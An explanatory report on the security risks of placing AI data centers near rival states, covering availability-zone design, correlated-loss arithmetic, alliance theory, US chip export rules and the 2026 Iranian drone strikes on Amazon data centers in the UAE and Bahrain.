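# Security risks of placing data centers and other computing infrastructure near a rival state

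## Why the location of computing infrastructure is a security question

Computing infrastructure is the physical equipment behind digital services: the data centers that hold the computers, the factories that make the chips, and the power lines and cables that serve both. It supplies compute, the processing power that companies and governments use to train and run AI and other software. Some of this equipment is within reach of a state that might one day want to damage it, spy on it or cut it off.

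Companies have mostly chosen data center sites for cheap power and good network links, and have planned more for floods and blackouts than for war. But individual sites have become very large, and armed forces have begun to depend on the AI that runs there. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition over AI, argues that data centers that train and run military AI could plausibly end up on rival states' target lists, as airfields and missile silos did during the Cold War. Many of these data centers would be dual-use, serving both civilian and military users, so an attack on one would also disrupt banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

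### What a data center contains

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers. A server is roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard, and operators stack servers in cabinets called racks. Nearly everything else on the site keeps the racks running. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes how transformers step down high-voltage electricity from the grid and a distribution unit then feeds it to the racks and the cooling system. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes until diesel generators start. Chillers or cooling towers remove the heat, and fiber-optic lines connect the building to the internet.

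Operators duplicate much of this. A "2N" site has a complete second set of power, cooling and network systems, and the top reliability tier allows about half an hour of downtime a year. Duplication protects a site well when a pump breaks, but an explosion can destroy the pump and its spare together.

Companies rarely publish how much computing a site can do, so analysts measure it by electric power. One megawatt (MW) supplies about 1,000 US households, and a large nuclear reactor produces 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt. Pilz and Heim estimate that a typical new data center drew about 20 MW in 2023. By November 2026, the largest AI site, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, could supply about 1,037 MW to its computing hardware alone, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin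 of about 2,263 MW for 2028. Epoch AI estimates these figures largely from satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together. One standard AI rack holds 72 Nvidia chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Companies can split training across distant sites, but the links between them add points of failure, and every extra site needs its own permits. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would stay the norm for about two years. It called this far from certain, since splitting the work lets a company use spare power in several places. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since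 August 2024, Epoch AI calculates, and by May 2026 it was equivalent to about 760,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

### How companies choose sites

Electricity is the first constraint on where data centers can be built. Epoch AI expected AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Smaller countries can host a few very large sites, but not most of the industry.

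After power, developers look for land, water or a cold climate for cooling, nearby fiber-optic cables, and a low risk of floods, storms and earthquakes. Being close to customers used to matter a great deal and still does for some services, but it matters little for AI. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds and Tokyo in about 50, while a language model may take ten seconds to write a long answer.

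Laws and subsidies also influence where companies build data centers. Some states impose data localization, a legal duty to keep certain data on servers inside the country; Pilz and Heim name Russia, China and Turkey. Others compete with tax breaks. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to extract siting motives from company reports, policy documents and news coverage of six large American firms. Microsoft and Oracle tended to choose sites based on regulation and tax incentives, Google and Meta looked for renewable power and good connections, and Amazon spread its sites out to follow demand. Firms chose the Middle East for its fiscal incentives, little competition for land and governments keen to build a digital economy. More than 90% of the firms' projected capacity is in North America, Western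 Europe and the Asia–Pacific, and fewer than ten regions, most of them US states, account for almost two-thirds of projected electricity demand.

Neither study lists a hostile neighbor among the main factors in choosing a site. This is weak evidence that companies ignore the danger, since a firm that worries about missiles has little reason to say so in an annual report, but it does suggest that security has rarely been the deciding factor. The choice is also hard to undo if relations with the neighbor later worsen. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that compute cannot move freely, because it needs power, cooling and fast connections wherever it goes.

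### Regions and availability zones

Hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centers and rent out their capacity, group their data centers into regions and divide the regions into availability zones so that they don't depend on any single building. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and cooling. Companies build the zones so that one can fail without disrupting the others. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has 123 zones in 39 regions, according to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*. Every region has at least three zones, all within 100 km of each other.

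The 100 km limit comes from a technique called synchronous replication. When a customer changes a record, the system writes the change in two zones before confirming it, so that the sudden loss of one zone destroys no data. Every change must therefore wait for a signal to travel to the other zone and back. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so zones 100 km apart add about one millisecond to each change, and sites 2,000 km apart would add at least twenty. The longer delay would noticeably slow a bank that processes long chains of small transactions. The bank could instead confirm each change first and copy it to the distant site afterward, but then it would lose the last few moments of data in a disaster.

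AWS's *Availability Zones*, a technical guide for customers, lists the shared disasters that the spacing between zones should protect against: failures of power, water or fiber, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. It does not list war, and missiles can easily reach sites a hundred kilometers apart, even though that distance is enough to protect against a tornado.

Regions are much further apart, and Amazon keeps them separate on purpose. When it opened its second region, in Ireland, its engineers considered joining the regions into one global network. They decided against it because errors could then spread from region to region, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). Because of this isolation, customers who want a copy of their data in another region generally have to arrange and pay for it, and sometimes the law forbids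 such a copy. In a country with one cloud region and a strict localization law, every backup of the protected data may be within 100 km of the original.

### What a nearby rival can do

Missile or drone attack is the danger that depends most on distance. A neighboring state can use short-range weapons, which are cheap and plentiful and give the defender little warning. A state on another continent needs long-range missiles, and it has fewer of those. Data centers are also easy to find because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where it is visible to satellites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database that tracks the largest sites using satellite images and permits. The buildings of one AI data center usually stand less than 10 km apart, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. An attacker can shut down a data center without hitting the servers by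 destroying its chillers or transformers, because hardware that draws 100 kilowatts per rack cannot run for long without cooling. Amazon's outages in the Gulf after Iranian strikes in 2026 showed that a state would attack such sites.

Sabotage depends only partly on distance. An agent can fly anywhere, but it is easier to slip across a land border, or to drag an anchor over a seabed cable in waters that one's own ships cross every day. Fences, cameras, guards and biometric locks protect the campus but not the power line that runs to it across open country. Operators install many backup generators (the plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238). These can keep a site running for a while, but they burn diesel that somebody has to deliver. Saboteurs could also get in during construction. About 3,000 people were working for several employers on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025,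 and vetting them all is hard.

The security of a data center's supply of chips and equipment depends on where its suppliers are. A data center in Iowa is far from any enemy, but it depends on chips from Taiwan, which is close to China and has foundries, companies that manufacture chips that others design. Transformers and cooling equipment can also have long waiting times. Governments can also stop deliveries from any distance through export controls or sanctions.

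Access through ownership or staff does not depend on distance either. The company that runs a data center answers to the courts and government of its home country, wherever the building is. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, treats this as a trade-off. Foreign operators may bring the high-capacity, AI-ready facilities a country wants, along with some exposure to foreign legal claims, while home-grown projects often run into delays or weak demand. People who rent cloud computing usually do not know where the hardware is, so they may not know what they are exposed to. A rival can also bribe a technician or hack a data center from any distance. Propaganda can also work from a distance, and *AI Sovereignty* raises the possibility that a rival could use it to stoke local resentment of data centers and the power and water projects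 they need.

Moving a site away from a rival helps a great deal against missiles, somewhat against saboteurs, and hardly at all against an embargo or a foreign court order. It can also replace one danger with another, since a government that sends its data to a distant ally to escape its neighbor's drones must then trust the ally.

### Correlated loss

Backup sites that are close together do not protect against correlated loss, which is the loss of several sites to one cause.

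Suppose a government keeps its records at two sites in the same border province, and each site has about a 5% chance of being destroyed in any year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both sites in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or about once in 400 years.

Now suppose that most of the danger comes from a single source. There is a 4% chance of a war that destroys both sites, and if there is no war, each site fails independently with a probability of 1%. The risk to each site is still about 5% (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496), so an inspector who looked at either site alone would not see any difference. But the risk of losing both is now about 4.0% (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0401), or once in 25 years, which is some sixteen times higher than before.

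Adding a third site in the same province leaves the risk of losing everything at 4.0%, because the war destroys that site too. If the second site is instead in a country that the war does not reach, and has only its own 1% risk, the chance of losing both falls to 0.0496 × 0.01, or about 0.05%. That is one-eightieth of the risk with every site in the province.

The possibility of war raises the risk of losing both sites even if a war would not necessarily destroy both. If there is an 8% chance of war, and each site would have an even chance of surviving it regardless of what happens to the other, the risk to each site is again about 5%. The risk of losing both is about 2%, eight times what it would be if the causes of loss were independent.

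In practice, a probability like the 4% is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate flood risk from decades of records, but no comparable record exists for war with a particular neighbor. Governments have to judge how likely war is, and political scientists have studied how they do it.

### What makes a neighbor threatening

Threat perception is a government's judgment of which states endanger it. The best-known account comes from the American political scientist Stephen Walt, who was puzzled by the Cold War. Walt's teacher Kenneth Waltz had argued that states band together against whichever state is strongest. But the United States was the strongest state, and rich countries such as West Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined it. In *The Origins of Alliance*, a book of 1987, Walt argued that states balance against threats, and that power is only part of a threat. There are four parts:

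- aggregate power, meaning a state's total resources, such as its population, economy and armed forces
- proximity, since nearby states can do harm more easily than distant ones
- offensive power, the military means to attack others
- aggressive intentions, as other governments perceive them

The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it was close to Europe and Japan, had an army suited to conquest, and seemed to want to expand. Walt also found that threatened states usually balance (seek allies against the threatening state) and rarely bandwagon (side with it).

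Applied to data centers, Walt's theory would imply that a government facing a strong, close, well-armed and hostile neighbor should want its vital computers out of that neighbor's range, ideally in an allied country. It should prefer equipment and operators from a distant power to those of the nearby rival, even if the distant power is stronger. In assessing the neighbor's offensive power, it should worry more about a thousand long-range drones than a thousand tanks, unless the tanks can reach the data center. Since the distance between the two countries is fixed, siting plans should change when the neighbor's behavior does. In an interview, *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (Fletcher Security Review, 2024), Walt explains Finland and Sweden's decision to join NATO in this way. Russia was no stronger than the Soviet Union had been, but it looked more dangerous and readier to take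 risks. Walt thinks the theory has held up reasonably well, though he admits he isn't the most objective judge.

Walt's theory is difficult to apply to this subject because it is about states, while companies choose most of the sites. A company may care less than its host government about a small chance of war, particularly if it has capacity elsewhere or expects somebody else to bear part of the loss. The theory should therefore fit government data better than it fits commercial data centers.

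### Abandonment and entrapment

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984), building on earlier work by Michael Mandelbaum, argues that states in an alliance fear both abandonment and entrapment, and that reducing one risk raises the other. Abandonment is desertion by an ally, in peacetime or in war. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) defines entrapment strictly, as an ally dragging a state into a reckless war against the state's own interests because the ally feels sure of its support. A state that keeps its distance from its ally's quarrels gives the ally a reason to leave, but promising unconditional support gives the ally a reason to take chances.

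With data centers, entrapment has the wider meaning of being drawn into an ally's conflict, even if the ally has done nothing reckless. For example, a country could be attacked for hosting its ally's forces or computers.

A country that mainly fears abandonment should welcome its ally's data centers, because having billions of dollars of property there, and perhaps some military computing, gives the ally a reason to defend the country. The data centers might strengthen extended deterrence, which is a state's promise to defend an ally, meant to discourage others from attacking it. But the country should be wary of storing all its own data with one protector, which could later withhold it. A country that mainly fears entrapment should instead turn away foreign military work or keep it apart from civilian sites. Snyder noted that a vague commitment gives a state more leverage over its ally,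 while a firm one does more to deter the enemy. A gigawatt data center is a very firm commitment because it is so hard to move, so a cautious protector would keep its most important compute on its own territory.

Walt's theory implies that a threatened country should want its important computers far from the border, while Snyder's implies that the same country may want to host an ally's computers because its territory is exposed.

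*Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on entrapment, in which weaker partners draw the United States into their wars. Scholars had found no war that the United States fought to defend a partner emboldened by an American promise. Looser forms of entanglement, such as concern for its reputation among allies, did contribute to its wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. These findings should reassure Washington more than they reassure a small country that hosts many American data centers, because the host has to worry about being attacked in a war that the United States is fighting.

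## How US chip export rules decided which countries could host AI data centers

A country cannot host a large AI data center without chips, even if it has cheap power, spare land and good cables. Most of the best AI chips come from American companies such as Nvidia, so the US government has a lot of influence over who gets them. Under the "foreign direct product rule", American export law also covers chips made abroad with American technology, such as those from a Taiwanese foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and grants export licenses.

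In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, because it expected the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services to use them. A year later it extended the restrictions to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and its Gulf neighbors, over other concerns, such as missile technology. It also began to require a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Other buyers in Poland or Brazil still needed no license.

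### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, then exempted buyers or capped their purchases according to where they were located and headquartered. The bureau pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also worried about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere.

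The top group consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in these countries could generally buy chips for data centers there without a license if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough compute to train a frontier model. Ownership counted as well as location, so an Emirati company's data center in France would not have qualified.

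The lowest group consisted of Macau and 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus, according to a list by the law firm Perkins Coie. The bureau kept its existing rules for this group, under which it normally refused a license.

Every other country was in the middle group, from Poland and Israel to India and the UAE. Buyers there could get chips in several ways, each with its own limit. The bureau set the limits in units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast a chip calculates. Perkins Coie equates the national quota of 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and the other chip counts here use the same conversion.

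- An eligible buyer could get about 1,700 chips a year with little more than a certificate.
- Buyers who applied for ordinary licenses shared a national quota of about 50,000 chips for the whole of 2025 to 2027. The bureau could double it for a government that promised to protect the chips.
- A company that passed a security review could install about 40,000 chips per country in early 2025 and about 320,000 by 2027, outside the national quota. The bureau set these figures to stay about a year behind the size of cluster that it thought the most advanced models would need.
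- A company from the top group that passed a similar review could build data centers almost anywhere outside the bottom group under a single authorization, as long as it kept most of its compute in top-group countries.

Hyperscalers would have relied mainly on the single authorization. Under it, they would have needed special permission to train the most powerful models (those that take more than 10²⁶ calculations) in a middle-group country, but they could have run finished models there for customers under security conditions.

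### The limits for a company with one million chips

The authorization came with three limits, which the Bureau of Industry and Security expressed as shares of all the AI computing power that a company owned, including its parent and subsidiaries. An American company with a million identical chips would have faced these ceilings:

| Location | Largest share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any single country outside the top group | 7% | 70,000 |
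| All countries outside the top group | 25% | 250,000 |
| All countries outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |

Because the ceilings overlap, the company would have had to build in at least four middle-group countries to use its full 250,000 there; three could have held only 210,000. It could then have put at most another 250,000 in places such as Germany or Japan, and the other half million would have stayed in the United States.

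Because the limits were shares of a company's worldwide total, a company at its limit could send more chips abroad only by owning more overall. Under the 7% limit, it would have needed about 7.1 million chips worldwide to place 500,000 in the UAE. Sending fewer but faster chips would not have helped, because the bureau calculated the shares by computing performance.

The 7% limit would also have reduced the damage from a war. If an enemy had destroyed every data center in one middle-group country, the company in our example would have lost at most 70,000 of its million chips. This was a side effect of a rule about theft and resale. No such limit applied in top-group countries such as Taiwan, where the same company could have placed 500,000 chips and a Taiwanese company could have kept all of its chips.

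### How the list compared with American alliances

Thirteen of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, were in the top group. The other nineteen were in the middle group: Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Turkey. The United States had promised to defend all of them, but it limited how many chips they could buy. The top group also included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the United States.

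Distance from a rival does not explain the list either. Finland and Norway were included while Poland and the three Baltic states were left out, though all six border Russia. The top group also included South Korea, which borders North Korea, and Taiwan, which lies across a strait from China and is claimed by it. Portugal, Iceland and Luxembourg were left out, though they are about as far from a hostile army as a European country can be. A government that applied Walt's theory of threats to data centers and cared mainly about keeping them intact would have preferred Portugal to Taiwan.

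The bureau had chosen the top group by other criteria. The government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from being passed on, and the country's companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the shared interests of the United States and its allies. These are reasonable tests of whether chips will end up in China. They have little to do with whether somebody might blow the chips up. (Taiwan's place in the chip supply chain would also have made it awkward to leave out.)

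The security conditions for approved companies show the same priorities. They included windowless server areas, background checks on staff, yearly certification by outside assessors, procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, and either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. A company also had to assess an adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunity to do harm. A careful company might have considered missiles in that assessment, but the specific measures were against thieves, spies and intruders.

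### Rescission and replacement

The new Trump administration abandoned the framework on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) describes the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. The European Commission had objected because the list split the European Union's single market in two.

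For the next eighteen months, the rule remained in the regulations, although the bureau had told its officials not to enforce it and had promised a replacement. This left exporters to work out which parts still bound them. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the bureau had to clarify that companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries still needed a license wherever their data centers were, because that requirement predated the framework.

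The government also loosened the rules for China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing export applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, subject to conditions, instead of refusing them almost automatically. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes the H200 as Nvidia's second most powerful graphics processor, the type of chip used for AI.

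Meanwhile, the US government began to promote AI exports as well as restrict them. President Trump created the American AI Exports program by executive order in July 2025. The program invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and security, and directs federal agencies to help finance the packages it selects. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that agreed to cooperate on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips to data centers. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the early members, and the UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026. Pax Silica is based on a political declaration, and membership does not entitle a country to chips.

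The replacement for the framework arrived in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that it deletes most of the framework, including the control on model weights. It keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. As of December 2026, a company generally needs a license to supply advanced AI chips in any of these cases:

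- The buyer is in one of the countries that needed a license before the framework, a list based on arms embargoes, missile technology and other security concerns. Close partners are exempt.
- The buyer is in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which the bureau added because it feared that chips would leak from there to China. Qualifying American companies are exempt, but the seller must report the sale.
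- The buyer or its parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips are going.
- The seller knows that the chips are for a data center that provides significant compute to such companies.

The last of these is new. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of performance, or about 760 high-end chips by Perkins Coie's conversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the performance of data centers that are linked to share work. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that companies could otherwise use data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

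The ceilings of 7%, 25% and 50% no longer apply. An American company with a million chips could now put all of them in Poland, or in Estonia a few kilometers from the Russian border, without a chip license. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, is on the list of countries that chips leak from.

### Who runs data centers abroad

The exemption for American companies in places such as Malaysia assumes that Washington can supervise them abroad. It therefore matters how much foreign compute they run, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* is an attempt to measure this. Aris Richardson of the research organization RAND and seven colleagues searched for data center projects in 193 countries in 2024. They asked an AI search tool a standard question about each country, ran ordinary searches where that found nothing clear, and checked the underlying articles and announcements by hand. They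 found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion.

American companies ran only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, they ran 27% and accounted for 56% of investment. Chinese companies ran 8% of all projects, worth 5% of total investment, and their share of AI investment rounded to zero. American companies mostly worked in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East, and Chinese companies in parts of Africa and South Asia. Projects from both appeared in only five countries, including Saudi Arabia.

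These figures are rough. The team could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which accounted for 36% of the investment. If American companies ran all of those, their share would be 84% instead of 48%. If the unknown projects resembled the known ones, it would be about 75% (48 ÷ 64). The researchers used investment to estimate computing capacity, although construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts. They counted plans that companies might never carry out, and probably undercounted China, where governments and companies publish less. Their data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

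Still, the estimate suggests that the United States has a source of control besides chip sales. An export license is most useful before a chip ships, but Washington could order an American company to keep records or turn away a customer for as long as the company runs the data center.

### How the UAE obtained its chips

The UAE wanted to become a center for AI and had money, land and energy. But it had close technology ties with China, and since 2023 it had needed American licenses for advanced AI chips. Under American pressure, its leading AI company, G42, started to cut those ties. It agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

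The United States and the UAE reached a larger deal in May 2025, two days after the bureau dropped the Diffusion Framework. During a visit by President Trump, they announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would largely operate. The UAE promised to tighten its protections against the diversion of American technology and to invest in data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. News reports described a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies in the UAE. Approvals came more slowly, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42.

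A campus of this size would have been very hard to fill under the old limits. Each rack of 72 chips draws at least 100 kilowatts, so five gigawatts could power at most about 3.6 million chips. If five American hyperscalers had shared the campus equally, each would have needed about ten million chips worldwide to stay within the 7% limit.

In July 2026, after Iran had struck data centers in the Gulf, the United States further loosened its export rules for the UAE. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reports that the bureau removed the country from its lists for chemical, biological and missile concerns and put it in a tier with Japan and South Korea. The Emirati government and approved companies can now receive AI chips without a license, but each company needs its own approval, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control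 Status* (2026). The change applied only to the UAE, not to Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In Snyder's terms, the UAE had reduced its risk of abandonment by tying itself more closely to the United States, but increased its risk of entrapment.

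### The dispute before the war

American analysts had argued for years about whether to allow large data centers in the Gulf. Critics, including Sam Winter-Levy and Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, worried that American technology would leak to China and that the data centers would be exposed to drones.

Leakage could occur if somebody smuggled chips out of the host country, a Chinese company rented them in place, or an employee stole the weights of an American model. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, thought the fear of smuggling was overblown because AI servers come in racks that weigh about two tons and an inspector can count them. That seems right about smuggling, but counting racks does not reveal who is using them over the internet, and the administration's own rule of November 2026 treats remote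 use as a serious gap.

Supporters of the deals also argued that the Gulf states had the money and electricity to build data centers without American chips, and would buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if they could not buy from Nvidia. The United States would then lose the sales and its influence over how the Gulf states used the technology. The history of G42 is some evidence for this view, because the company gave up Chinese partners to get American chips and would have had no reason to do so if the United States had flatly refused to sell them.

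The argument depends on whether China could have filled the gap, which was doubtful in 2025. Richardson and colleagues had found almost no AI investment under Chinese operators, though their data on China was poor. Washington was also trying to make the alternative less attractive. On the day it dropped the framework, the bureau warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's AI chips. The Gulf states probably could not have built anything like a 5-gigawatt campus with Chinese chips then. They might have been able to a few years later, so supporters could reasonably say it was better to win such customers early.

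Recent attacks in the region supported the warning about drones. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil-processing plant and briefly cut the kingdom's oil output by about half. In January 2022, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles and killed three people. Abu Dhabi is a little over 200 kilometers across the water from Iran. The UAE had American air-defense systems and hosted American forces, which offered some protection but also gave Iran more reason to attack.

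An Iranian drone can hit a data center whichever company made its chips, so the argument about Chinese suppliers is no response to this warning. Using American operators, the main safeguard against leakage, could make the exposure worse. It would keep the campus under American law and make it harder for Chinese customers to get access, but it would also make the campus an American asset within easy range of Iran. The United States could have reduced the risk by capping the share of any company's compute in one country, as the 7% limit had done, or by asking for hardened buildings. The planners of the Abu Dhabi campus revised its design only after the strikes of 2026.

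## Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing hundreds of missiles and drones at neighboring states, many of which hosted American forces. By the end of March 2, Iranian drones had damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Fortune (2026) reported that this was believed to be the first time anyone had deliberately bombed data centers from the air in a conflict.

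### How the outage spread

The notices AWS posted for its customers are the most detailed public account. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces the notices for the UAE, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces those for Bahrain.

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" struck a data center in az2, one of three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region, and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators, which took the zone offline. Amazon told customers to use the other two zones and said that anyone already running across several zones was unaffected. About seventeen hours later, az3 also lost power, again disrupting customers who had just moved there. Amazon had given the usual advice, which would have been right for an ordinary fire.

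Amazon reported problems in its Bahrain region three minutes before it reported new ones in its UAE region, more than 400 km away. A company in Dubai that kept its backups in Bahrain would have had trouble in both places on the same morning, although only one of the Bahrain region's zones was down at that point.

Until early on March 3, Amazon mostly described these failures as "localized" power issues. It then announced that drones had directly struck two of its UAE sites and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. The announcement came nearly 36 hours after the first report of disruption, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The explosions damaged buildings and power equipment, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

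The problems affected almost every AWS service in the UAE, including EC2, which rents out virtual servers; S3, which stores files; DynamoDB, a database; and the web console customers use to manage the other services. Losing the console made it harder for customers to move their systems elsewhere. Banking, payment and delivery apps stopped working.

### Why three zones were not enough

Amazon designed S3 to survive the total loss of one zone. S3 ran normally while only one zone, az2, was down, but its error rate climbed when a second, az3, failed.

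A toy example shows why such a system can survive the loss of one zone but not two. Suppose a file consists of two numbers, 5 and 9. The system stores the 5 in one zone, the 9 in another and their sum, 14, in the third. If any one zone is destroyed, the system can work out the missing number from the other two, since 14 − 5 = 9. But if only the 14 survives, the file could have been 5 and 9, 6 and 8, or any other pair that adds up to 14. The advantage of this method is that it takes up only one and a half times the space of the original file, while three full copies would take up three times. Real storage systems use more elaborate versions of the same idea.

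Storing full copies of the data does not solve the problem either. DynamoDB keeps three copies in different zones and accepts a change only when at least two have recorded it. Without this rule, a broken connection between zones could leave two copies with conflicting versions of a bank balance. If two zones fail, the third may still have an intact copy, but one copy is not a majority, so the database stops accepting changes.

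Losing two of three zones can also leave too few machines. For three equal zones to cover the loss of one, each can use at most two-thirds of its capacity, so that the remaining two can take over the work at full capacity. If a second zone then fails, the last would have twice the work it can handle. In March, the third UAE zone, az1, kept its existing servers running, but for a time customers could not start new ones there.

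Amazon would have gained little protection against Iran by paying for more zones and copies so that the region could survive the loss of two zones. All the zones in a region are within 100 km of each other, and the Shahed-136, the type of drone that Iran used, can fly well over 1,000 km. The reliable protection was a copy on another continent, but customers had to make it themselves, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out. On March 3 Amazon urged all customers with workloads in the Middle East to move them to the United States, Europe or Asia, subject to their "data residency requirements". That exception covered all the records that a bank was legally required to keep in the country.

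### From outage to permanent loss

Amazon's forecasts for the UAE grew steadily worse.

| Date in 2026 | What Amazon expected in the UAE |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery within hours |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| March 3 | A "prolonged" recovery |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | No recovery of data held only in az2; work continuing on the rest |

Bahrain fared worse still. On April 1 Iran struck an Amazon site there, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026). Bahrain lost a second zone that month, and Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline. MongoDB, which runs databases for customers on Amazon's servers, said in its status report *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' databases in Bahrain were not running, and that nobody could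 move them, change them or restore them from backups there. In September MongoDB marked the incident as resolved to tidy up its status page, but said it was still going on.

Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that on September 15 Amazon gave up on restoring data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in az2, one of its three UAE zones. Data that Amazon had spread across the three UAE zones may still be recoverable, because az1 survived the first attacks and engineers are still working on az3. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand. In its September notice, Amazon also listed az1 among the affected zones but did not explain what had happened to it since March.

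Most customers had left by then. Amazon kept telling customers in Bahrain to leave during the month or so between the loss of the first zone and the second. The permanent losses therefore fell on customers who could not leave or did not try, and on those in az2 who had no other copy of their data when the fire started. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* notes that Amazon has not published how many customers lost data or how much they lost.

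Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which tracks Amazon's status feed, lists a major outage in Amazon's UAE and Bahrain regions. The most recent notices are from September. Amazon stopped billing for the affected services in the spring. It says it is committed to both countries and is replacing equipment in the UAE, but it does not plan to give its next update on Bahrain until early 2027.

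### Iran's reasons and the evidence for them

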